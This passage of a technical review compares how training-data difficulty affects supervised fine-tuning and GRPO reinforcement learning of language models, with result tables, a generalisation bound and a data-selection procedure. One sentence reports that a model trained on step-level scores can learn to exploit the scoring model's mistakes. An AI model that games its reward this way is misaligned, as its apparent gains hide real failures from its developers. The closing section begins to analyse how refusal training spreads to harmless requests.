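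|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easiest third | 60.11% | 68.52% | 30.86% | 25.93% |
| Middle third | 64.44% | 66.05% | 57.41% | 41.36% |
| Hardest third | 64.56% | 46.91% | 55.56% | 63.58% |
| 30% middle, 70% hardest | 69.67% | 64.81% | 60.49% | 64.81% |
| 20% easiest, 30% middle, 50% hardest | 72.11% | 69.14% | 52.47% | 60.49% |
| 50% easiest, 30% middle, 20% hardest | 71.89% | 68.52% | 61.11% | 57.41% |
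| Random failures | 69.89% | 68.52% | 51.85% | 54.94% |

On FinChain, after training on only the hardest third, the worst group was the easiest failures, at 46.91%. The 20/30/50 mixture again had the highest overall score, but the reversed 50/30/20 mixture answered only two fewer questions correctly. Combining the middle and hardest thirds gave the best result on the worst group. The FinChain results therefore support training on several levels more clearly than favouring the hardest one.

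The tables report one final run for each kind of training data, so small leads may be luck. Random sampling beat hardest-only training on both datasets, by 3.1 and 5.3 points, which is less likely to be luck. But the test versions came from the same templates as the training data, so the gains show that the model handled new names and numbers better in familiar problems. They may not extend to unfamiliar problems.

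Hardest-only training probably made the model fail some questions it could already answer. On GSM-Symbolic, the model scored 69.29% before training. If it had kept all its correct answers and fixed 82% of its failures, its average over the three failure groups, it would have reached about 94%. It reached 83%, a shortfall of 11 points. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 8 points for both the 20/30/50 mixture and random sampling. These estimates are rough because the three failure groups contain 399 questions, while a score of 69.29% on 990 questions implies only 304 failures. None of the runs trained on problems the model had already solved, so it isn't clear how much of this loss such problems would have prevented.

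### A translation task where hard examples did best

Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained a translation model to use the terms in a glossary. Spanish-speaking developers, for example, say "pull request" in English, but a translation model may write *solicitud de extracción*. They called an example hard if an earlier version of their model, translating without the glossary, missed at least one required term. In the easy examples, that model already produced every required term, so the right answer could be given without the glossary.

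Researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model six times, each time on 76,000 glossary examples with a different share of hard ones. The table shows how often each resulting version used the required term in the test.

| Hard share of the glossary examples | Term accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

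Using only hard glossary examples gave the highest score, and general translation quality did not suffer. But every run also included the same 682,431 examples of other translation tasks, so the glossary examples made up only a tenth of the training data. The other tasks presumably protected the model's general translation skills.

Training on only hard examples also scored only slightly higher than the better mixtures. The random sample had almost the same share of hard examples as the 50% mixture, yet it scored 2.2 points higher. If mixtures this similar can differ by that much, the leads of 0.7 points over the 75% mixture and 1.4 over the random sample could come from chance differences between training runs. Liao and Melero report that the lead over the random sample is statistically significant, but their test accounts only for the choice of test sentences. The 11-point gap between no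 hard examples and only hard examples is much more convincing.

### The earlier debate

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions. Two found better results with easy data and two with hard data, and one study in each pair used reinforcement learning. The fifth found the best transfer between problems of similar difficulty.

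On the easy side, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard training data one can get from easy data. They measured accuracy on hard questions after easy training, after hard training and without training, and computed

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

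"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" measures how much of the accuracy gained by training on hard data can be recovered by training on easy data instead. If accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, easy data recovers 80% of the gain. In the paper's experiments with models such as Llama-2-70B, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. The paper's explanation is that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. This fits its methods, which included fine-tuning but also two that leave the model's weights unchanged: putting up to ten examples in the prompt and training a small classifier on the frozen model. A high percentage can also describe a tiny gain if training on hard data adds little.

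They also found that training on easy data can be better when hard examples cost more to collect or have more labelling errors. But their measure covers only hard test questions, so it does not show whether training on hard data helps on easy questions.

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) found that models that solve a hard problem sometimes fail an easier one, and that hard data reduced this inconsistency more than easy data did. Neither result shows whether hard data alone works better than a mixture.

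### Transfer across ten levels

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings were part of the problem, because questions that people find hard may be easy for a model. They estimated difficulty from the public test results of thousands of language models, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each language model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, chosen to fit the observed answers:

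$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 12 per cent chance for one of difficulty 3. The resulting rankings of difficulty had little relation to most human measures of it. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on the harder problems in MATH.

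The researchers took six datasets covering science, maths, expert knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, and divided each by difficulty into ten equal levels. They fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. They then tested each model on the other nine levels and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

Training on one difficulty level helped most at neighbouring levels, and the benefit shrank with distance. At distant levels, accuracy was sometimes lower than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions became worse at the easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between levels, but the Llama models mostly did not.

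These results are evidence against assuming that training on hard problems will also prepare a model for easy ones, but Kordi and colleagues did not train on any mixtures. Their training sets were also small, from about 76 examples per level in the smallest dataset to about 1,200 in the largest, and they trained each model for five passes through its set. Some of the declines may therefore come from overfitting.

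Training on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by the models wherever they could get them. They presumably found fewer replacements for the hardest problems, so the hardest levels may have kept more of the original solutions. This would also complicate comparisons across levels.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on only very hard maths problems, only very easy ones, and a diverse mixture. It used on-policy distillation, where a student model answers problems and learns from a teacher model's feedback. Models trained on the mixture generally did better than those trained on either extreme. The three sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

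### The best difficulty depends on the amount of data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied difficulty and the number of examples together. (They are a different team from the two Liu teams behind the cross-format and code studies.) They mainly measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. In a preliminary test, they divided three datasets into thirds and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each.

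| Training dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000) | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000) | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Fine-tuning on the hardest third never gave the best result. A third covers a different range of lengths in each dataset, so these rows cannot show the effect of dataset size.

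The main experiment used OpenMath, sorted into seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. Models were trained on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from one range at a time. For a given number of examples, accuracy on three maths tests rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. With more examples, the peak moved towards harder problems.

The pattern was similar with two other measures of difficulty. When difficulty was measured by the untrained model's loss on the solution, the best range moved from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with a lot. When it was measured by a larger model's failure rate, the best range moved from 0–25% to 25–50%. The hardest ranges, with losses of 1.8–2.2 and failure rates of 75–100%, were not the best with either little or a lot of data.

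Comparing equal numbers of examples also favours hard data, because training on longer solutions uses much more computation. Solutions in the longest range have at least four times as many tokens as those in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

Artificial maths problems, with difficulty set by the number of operations, showed where models improved. Fine-tuning on easy problems raised accuracy on easy ones and lowered it on harder ones. Fine-tuning on problems that were too hard for the amount of data lowered accuracy at every level, even though the training loss had stopped falling. Training on too few hard examples can therefore damage the existing skills that harder problems require.

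### The two-term bound

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on the test loss. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $\hat R$ the average loss on them, and $R_{\text{test}}$ the average loss on the test distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R + C\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C \, V$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss for one example. $K$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of possible models after and before fine-tuning, so it measures how much fine-tuning changes the model. $V$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Both losses are averages over the models that fine-tuning might produce.

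The square-root term bounds the generalisation gap, the extra loss on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Harder data may require a larger change to the model and so a larger $K$, but more examples shrink the whole term. The last term bounds the extrapolation gap, the extra loss caused by differences between the test and training problems. If the test contains many hard problems, harder training data reduces $V$, but more examples of the same kind as the existing training data do not.

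Suppose $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the training loss is zero. Suppose also that $K = 50$ and $V = 0.3$ for easy data, and $K = 500$ and $V = 0.1$ for hard data. A stronger starting model needs less change, so its values of $K$ are set to 40 per cent of these, which gives 20 for easy data and 200 for hard data.

| Case | Bound with easy data | Bound with hard data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 0.50 | 0.61 |
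| 100,000 examples | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 examples, stronger starting model | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The bound is lower for easy data with 1,000 examples and lower for hard data with 100,000. With the stronger starting model, the bound is already slightly lower for hard data at 1,000. The experimental results are consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and on the artificial problems a better-prepared starting model peaked at a higher difficulty.

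The numbers in this example are invented, and an upper bound doesn't determine the actual loss. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger $K$ for harder data is their interpretation and doesn't follow from the bound.

The bound also gives a reason to mix difficulty levels, although the experiments did not test mixtures. If half the test problems are easy and half are hard, training on only the hardest problems gives $V = 0.5$. A mixture with 75 per cent hard problems gives $V = 0.25$, and an equal mixture gives $V = 0$. More hard examples cannot remove this difference, but transfer between levels may make it unimportant in practice.

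### When easier problems need to stay in the mixture

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, tried to measure that transfer during training. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on difficulty level $i$. Their relative transfer from level $j$ to level $i$ is

$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

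A value of 1 means a small step on level $j$ lowers the loss on level $i$ as much as a step on level $i$ would, and a negative value means the step raises that loss. Unlike the dot product of two gradients, this ratio can differ between the two directions. With gradients of $(1, 0)$ on easy problems and $(2, 1)$ on hard ones, transfer from hard to easy is 2 and transfer from easy to hard is 0.4. These values differ only because the gradients differ in size, so a high value may just mean that the model has little left to learn from the easy problems.

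One study compared three schedules for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same amount of data. The curriculum moved from easy to hard problems, the random schedule drew from all difficulty levels throughout, and the third followed the curriculum but replaced half of the examples in each stage with random ones.

| Task | Curriculum | Half curriculum, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
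| Artificial school maths | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Programming | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

In the final stage of the curriculum, training on the hardest level transferred well to the easier levels on Sudoku, but much less well on the other two tasks. This fits the scores, since Sudoku was the only task where the model did best when it finished on hard problems alone. One likely reason is that a Sudoku with many blanks becomes one with few blanks as the solver fills it in, so every hard example contains easier ones.

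Ding and Ye then adjusted the mixture during training. Their method keeps more of the data at the current level when transfer to the other levels is strong, and otherwise brings back data from the levels that benefit least. It scored 0.231, 0.428 and 0.619 on the three tasks, the best result on each, although its lead on programming was only 1.2 points. The model had already been trained on the easier levels before the curriculum reached the hardest, so the Sudoku result does not show that a developer could have skipped them.

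### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an easy example. In the translation study, the model could already produce every term in the easy examples, so they taught it little about using a glossary. In the study by Mondorf and colleagues, the model still failed on even the easiest examples, and including them helped. Both results are consistent with dropping examples the model has already mastered while keeping a range of difficulty among the rest. The model may then forget what it had mastered. The translation runs included a large background mixture to guard against this, but the template runs had nothing comparable.

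Transfer also depends on the distance between levels. All versions of a template share the same solution steps, so a model that learns the hardest versions has practised what the easier ones need. The ten levels of Kordi and colleagues contain different questions, and the hardest may depend on facts or methods that don't help with the easiest. As these differences would suggest, hard training transferred better between versions of a template. Splitting data into only two or three groups can also hide poor transfer between levels, because each group then contains a wide range of difficulty.

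The amount of data probably explains some of the remaining differences. Kordi and colleagues trained their models on at most about 1,200 examples, an amount at which Liu and colleagues found that relatively easy data works best. The translation study used 76,000 glossary examples. But these studies also differ in task, model and measure of difficulty, and nobody has varied the amount of data while comparing hardest-only training with a mixture. A result from 76,000 examples may therefore not hold for a developer who has 2,000.

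A recent recipe for choosing maths training data takes a middle course. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) divides the problems from each source into an easier and a harder cluster, discards the easier one, and draws more examples from sources whose remaining problems are harder. With $\bar d_s$ as the average difficulty of what remains in source $s$, and $N$ as the total number of examples, the number from that source is

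$$N_s = N \, \frac{e^{\bar d_s}}{\sum_r e^{\bar d_r}}$$

Three sources with average difficulties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 would supply 19, 31 and 51 per cent of the data, close to the 20/30/50 mixture that did best on the templates. Every source stays in the mixture, but the discarded clusters may include problems the model could already solve. Testing the model on those problems before and after training would show whether accuracy falls and some need to be put back.

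## Reinforcement learning on the hardest problems

In supervised fine-tuning, a hard problem comes with a written solution for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the model never solves a problem, there are no correct answers to reinforce, so the most useful problems are usually hard for the model but not impossible.

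### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of the most common algorithms for this kind of training. The word "group" means a set of answers to one problem in GRPO, but a subset of the data in group DRO.

For each problem, the model writes $n$ answers, often eight. Answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that problem:

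$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the $n$ rewards, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Most versions also include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and some don't divide by $s$.

If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

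### The chance of a learning signal

Let $p$ be the pass rate, the chance that one answer is correct. All $n$ answers are correct with probability $p^n$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of getting at least one of each, and so some learning signal, is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
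| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Problems with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95 start with the same chance of a signal, but as the model improves, that chance rises for the hard problem and falls for the easy one. With eight answers per problem, it rises from 0.34 to 0.83 when the hard problem's pass rate reaches 0.2, and falls from 0.34 to 0.08 when the easy problem's reaches 0.99. This is a good reason to prefer hard problems, except those whose pass rate stays at zero.

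Sets of answers that give no training signal are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 sets of four answers from Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, and in 69% of the sets the answers were all correct or all wrong. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), checkpoints with a larger share of problems on which every answer failed tended to have lower relative performance (correlation −0.86). This doesn't prove that the missing signal lowered performance, since weaker models also fail more problems.

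When every answer fails, the penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that updates based on this penalty alone can make the model drift or even unlearn hard problems.

### Estimating the pass rate

Developers estimate a problem's pass rate by having the model attempt it several times. A few attempts are enough to tell easy problems from hard ones, but not hard problems from impossible ones. In eight attempts, a model fails every time with probability 66 per cent if its pass rate is 5 per cent, and 17 per cent if its pass rate is 20 per cent. After eight straight failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the pass rate is still 31 per cent. It falls to 9 per cent after 32 straight failures and 2.3 per cent after 128.

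Many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. Putting an estimated pass rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the standard unbiased estimate, based on $N$ answers of which $c$ are correct:

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

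With 2 correct answers out of 16, this gives a pass@8 of 0.77, while the simpler method gives 0.66.

A pass rate of zero can also mean that the answer key is wrong. One question in the same study asks for the total cost of a man's pills over 14 days. The model correctly answers $574, but the key has $41, the cost for one day. For another question, the key has 18 and the model writes 18.00, which a strict checker could reject.

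*Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a check for wrong answer keys in a dataset that takes little compute. A strong model answered each question once, and a second model judged that about 80% of the answers matched the key. Four more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed the keys for another 8% of the dataset. The remaining 12% or so includes both wrong keys and very hard questions, so someone has to read those questions to tell which is which.

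### The hardest tenth against a random tenth

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compares ways to choose training problems when a developer can use only a tenth of them. Before training, each model answered every GSM8K problem five times. The researchers then ran GRPO on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median, or a random tenth. Each run had 1,000 updates, and each update used eight answers to one problem. The researchers repeated the experiment on puzzles about tracking swapped objects. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

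| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Puzzles, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

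Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best every time. Its lead over training on a random tenth on GSM8K was nearly five points for the two Qwen models but about one point for Phi-4 and Llama, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The puzzle results are less certain, because a tenth of the training set was only 12 puzzles and the test had 125.

The learning signal explains much of this. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of updates on the hardest tenth of problems had a signal, compared with 19% on a random tenth and 4% on the easiest tenth. The hardest tenth must therefore have included many problems the model could sometimes solve.

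The gains are suspiciously large, though. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, Qwen3-14B must have started below 61%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) reports 88.2% on GSM8K for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B before training. Some of the improvement that Pikus and colleagues measured may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning.

The paper also compared training on the full set with training only on problems the model initially failed, meaning those with a pass rate below 25%. This is closer to a test of training on the hardest problems alone against training on a mixture.

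| Task and model | Failed problems only | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 92% | 85% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 84% | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 86% | 85% |
| Puzzles, Phi-4 | 98% | 97% |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 73% | 66% |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-8B | 81% | 84% |

Training on the failed problems gave better results in five of the six comparisons, although two of those leads were only one point. It gave worse results for Qwen3-8B on the puzzles, where the model had failed only 13 training puzzles. Repeating so few puzzles for 1,000 updates may have caused overfitting.

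The paper also reports that Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025, a much harder maths competition, improved only when the model was trained on the hardest tenth. Its pass@8 rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, but the test had only 15 questions, so the model solved six instead of five.

### Reweighting problems and reallocating attempts

A developer can also keep every problem and change how much each one influences training as the model improves. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues sorted maths problems into ten bins by a running estimate of pass@8. Bin 0 holds problems with a pass@8 below 0.1, bin 1 those from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A problem changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that noise does not move it back and forth.

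Two methods, Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO, were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to bins of problems with a high recent loss, much as group DRO does, and multiplies the advantages in each bin by its weight. Rollout-GDRO keeps the weights fixed and changes the number of answers generated per problem. That number can range from 2 to 12, but the average stays at 4, which is the number ordinary GRPO used for every problem.

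The number of answers varies because some bins give noisier gradients than others. If $v_b$ is the gradient variance from a single answer in bin $b$, the total noise is lowest when the number of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. Suppose two bins are equally common and one has four times the variance of the other. With an average of four answers, the noisier bin should get about 5.3 and the other about 2.7.

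The table shows pass@8 on the test benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These are relative gains of 9% to 13%, or about 5 to 7 percentage points. Panaganti and colleagues describe the extra weight as moving to a "reasoning frontier". It settled on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9. These problems are hard but not the hardest. If the attempts are independent, the model solves them on about 11% to 25% of attempts. Some of the paper's captions label bin 0 "solved" and the high bins the hardest, which reverses the paper's own definition.

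The definition of loss probably explains why the weight did not move to bin 0. The method computes the loss from the advantages, which average zero over the answers to each problem and are all zero when every answer fails. A high loss therefore does not mean a high failure rate, whereas in ordinary group DRO it roughly does.

It is unclear how much the method helped with the problems in bin 0. At the end of the Prompt-GDRO run with the 1.7B model, about 45% of the training problems were still in bin 0. In a separate small test on the MATH dataset, however, Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

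### The case for medium difficulty

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that practitioners routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), for example, trained a model to judge scientific images and kept only the queries that the model had judged correctly one to seven times out of eight. *DRIFT* (2026) sets narrower limits, applying full GRPO updates at pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8. In that range, at least 83% of sets of eight answers should include both correct and incorrect ones and so provide a training signal.

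The study of sample difficulty that used the unbiased pass@k estimate tested such a filter on MATH. Training on problems that the starting model had solved at least once in eight attempts raised average accuracy over the full set from 37.6% to 38.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B version. The gain for DeepSeek-Math-7B was also about half a point. (The paper's definitions differ on whether the filter also removed problems solved all eight times.)

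Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts scored 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points below training on the full set for the same three models. Removing those problems from the full set helped slightly. This doesn't contradict the results of Pikus and colleagues, because their hardest tenth included problems that the models sometimes solved.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also shows how training on a very hard problem can harm a model. The researchers trained a model on a single geometry problem that it sometimes got right by writing just "40" with no reasoning. GRPO reinforced these lucky answers. Over 58 updates, the model's average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. Responses got shorter before accuracy fell, so a sudden drop in length is a useful warning.

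*CircuitLens* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-Math models, warns that choosing training problems of medium difficulty can give worse results on the hardest test problems than choosing them at random. It also found that how useful a problem was depended on the size of the model and the rest of the training pool.

### Problems the model never solves

Taking more attempts helps if the pass rate is small but not zero. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance of a signal rises from 8% with eight attempts to 92% with 256. But *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows the limit of this approach on a task where a model had to press coloured buttons in the right order. When the starting model succeeded 60% of the time, GRPO raised its success rate to 100% within eight updates. With a different button order, sets of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

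More attempts also require more computation. When Beliaev raised the number of answers from 8 to 16 without increasing total computation, accuracy on hard maths problems rose only from 30.1% to 31.7%.

Several methods change the signal instead. Dynamic sampling, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists among the existing remedies, replaces sets of answers that are all correct or all wrong with new ones. This avoids wasted updates but does not help the model solve the problems it replaces. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* scores answers against a fixed reference instead of their own average, so a set of failures still changes the model. On average, this raises the chance of at least one success, but the effect shrinks towards zero as the pass rate does, so it can't do much for a problem the model almost never solves.

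VeriGate adds scores for individual reasoning steps, which can distinguish a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one. Another model produces these scores, and VeriGate warns that a model trained on them instead of the final check can learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

Giving the model part of a solution has worked better. Beliaev's method gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to continue. Every ten updates, it adjusts the length of these hints to keep the average success rate near 50%, with somewhat longer hints for harder problems. The model does not train on the hint text, and the method gradually removes the hints over the last fifth of training.

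With the same training computation, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.2% on new hard problems without hints, compared with 30.1% after ordinary GRPO and 36.2% after training with hints of fixed length. Dropping the unsolved problems from training gave 30.8%. The trained model solved about 17% of the problems that the starting model had failed on all 16 attempts, using a single attempt without hints, though the starting model may have been able to solve some of these occasionally.

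Beliaev also varied the target success rate. A target of 12.5% gave an accuracy of 41.9%, and one of 87.5% gave 43.8%. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave 46.5% to 48.2%, with differences within the margin of error. These results support choosing a target in a broad middle range, but the targets are success rates with hints. Finishing a half-solved problem half the time is different from solving a whole problem half the time, so the experiment does not show which problems to choose without hints.

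### Hard problems alone or with easier ones

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) directly compared training on only the hardest problems with training on mixtures. They collected 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each. They trained the model on these alone, or together with easier problems that it solved at least about 30% of the time. Their method adds a second copy of each hard problem with a short piece of a human-written solution as a hint. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt without hints.

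| Training data | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard and 256 easier | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard with hints and 1,000 easier | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Without hints, training on the hard problems alone gave the best result on those problems, but adding easier ones gave better results on both competitions. The hard problems were the worst group in every run, so training on them alone is better here by the worst-group standard. With hints, the model could learn from 1,000 easier problems and lose little on the hard ones.

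The starting model scored 0.6%, so some pass rates were slightly above zero even after 128 failures, which is why ordinary GRPO could make any progress. The model trained on the same hard problems that appear in the table, so part of the improvement may be memorised answers. The scores on the two competitions don't have that problem.

Qu and colleagues attribute the mixtures' poor results on hard problems to interference. Once the model earns rewards on some problems, training mostly improves those and makes less progress on the rest. They tested this by pairing one hard problem with one easy one. An unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one, while a closely related one sped it up slightly. Dilution may also have contributed in the larger experiment, where adding 1,000 easier problems reduced the hard ones to a fifth of the set.

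Qu and colleagues tried to encourage more varied answers by rewarding randomness in the choice of tokens, allowing larger updates after rare successes, and optimising pass@k directly. None of these methods made more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary training did. Imitating the full human-written solutions did even worse, scoring 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME.

Long training on hard problems can also damage performance on easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; not the Nguyen team that used the duality gap) showed this with a small image classifier. The classifier was pretrained on handwritten digits, some of them rare, and then trained with GRPO on mostly rare digits. Pass@k rose at first and later fell, as the loss on the common digits kept increasing. In language models, training on a mix of easy and hard problems mainly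 improved performance on the easier ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but prolonged training on them led to forgetting.

### A selection rule

For GRPO with eight answers per problem, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Let the starting model answer every problem eight times, with the same length limit and sampling settings as in training.
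2. Use the problems with one to six successes as the main training set, and draw those with one or two more often.
3. For problems with no success, check the answer key and the scoring, then sample 24 more answers. If any is correct, add the problem to the main set. If none is, train on it with a partial solution or set it aside.
4. Keep problems with seven or eight successes to about 5 per cent of the training data.
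5. Update the pass rates from the answers the model writes during training, and move problems between these categories as the rates change.

The range of one to six successes is slightly wider than DRIFT's limits of 0.2 to 0.8 because eight attempts are too few to measure a pass rate precisely. The preference for one or two successes is based on the results on hard GSM8K problems and on Prompt-GDRO, which put its weight on problems with pass rates of 11% to 25%. This preference matters most when the budget is small.

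The extra 24 attempts help avoid discarding useful problems. A developer who discarded problems after eight failed attempts would lose about a sixth of those with a pass rate of 0.2. The model has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing all 32 attempts at such a problem.

The 5 per cent share follows Beliaev, who included that proportion of GSM8K problems in every run and found that accuracy on them did not decline. As in a supervised mixture, the solved problems are included to prevent forgetting. If accuracy on them falls, the share should go up.

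*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends logging from the first update the share of answer sets that give no signal. A rising share is a reason to measure the pass rates again. Counting the all-correct and all-wrong sets separately helps explain the rise. More all-correct sets mean the training set has become too easy, while more all-wrong sets mean it is too hard or the model is getting worse.

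No study has tested these thresholds together. In the CircuitLens experiments, the value of a problem varied with the model and the pool, so a developer should also train on a random sample of the same size and compare the results at each difficulty level.

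## When conditions call for opposite behaviour: refusals and conflicting preferences

In most of the comparisons so far, the same answer was good in every condition. A maths problem has the same solution with or without typing errors, so training on the noisy version could also help with the clean one. But similar inputs sometimes call for opposite responses. A model should refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one with nearly the same wording, and two groups of users may want different answers to the same question. Training on only the worst condition can do the most damage in these cases, because what the model learns from it is wrong for the other condition.

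### Why refusals spread

Suppose a model can't yet tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes and refuses both with probability $r$. Its losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = -\ln r, \qquad L_{\text{look-alike}} = -\ln(1-r)$$

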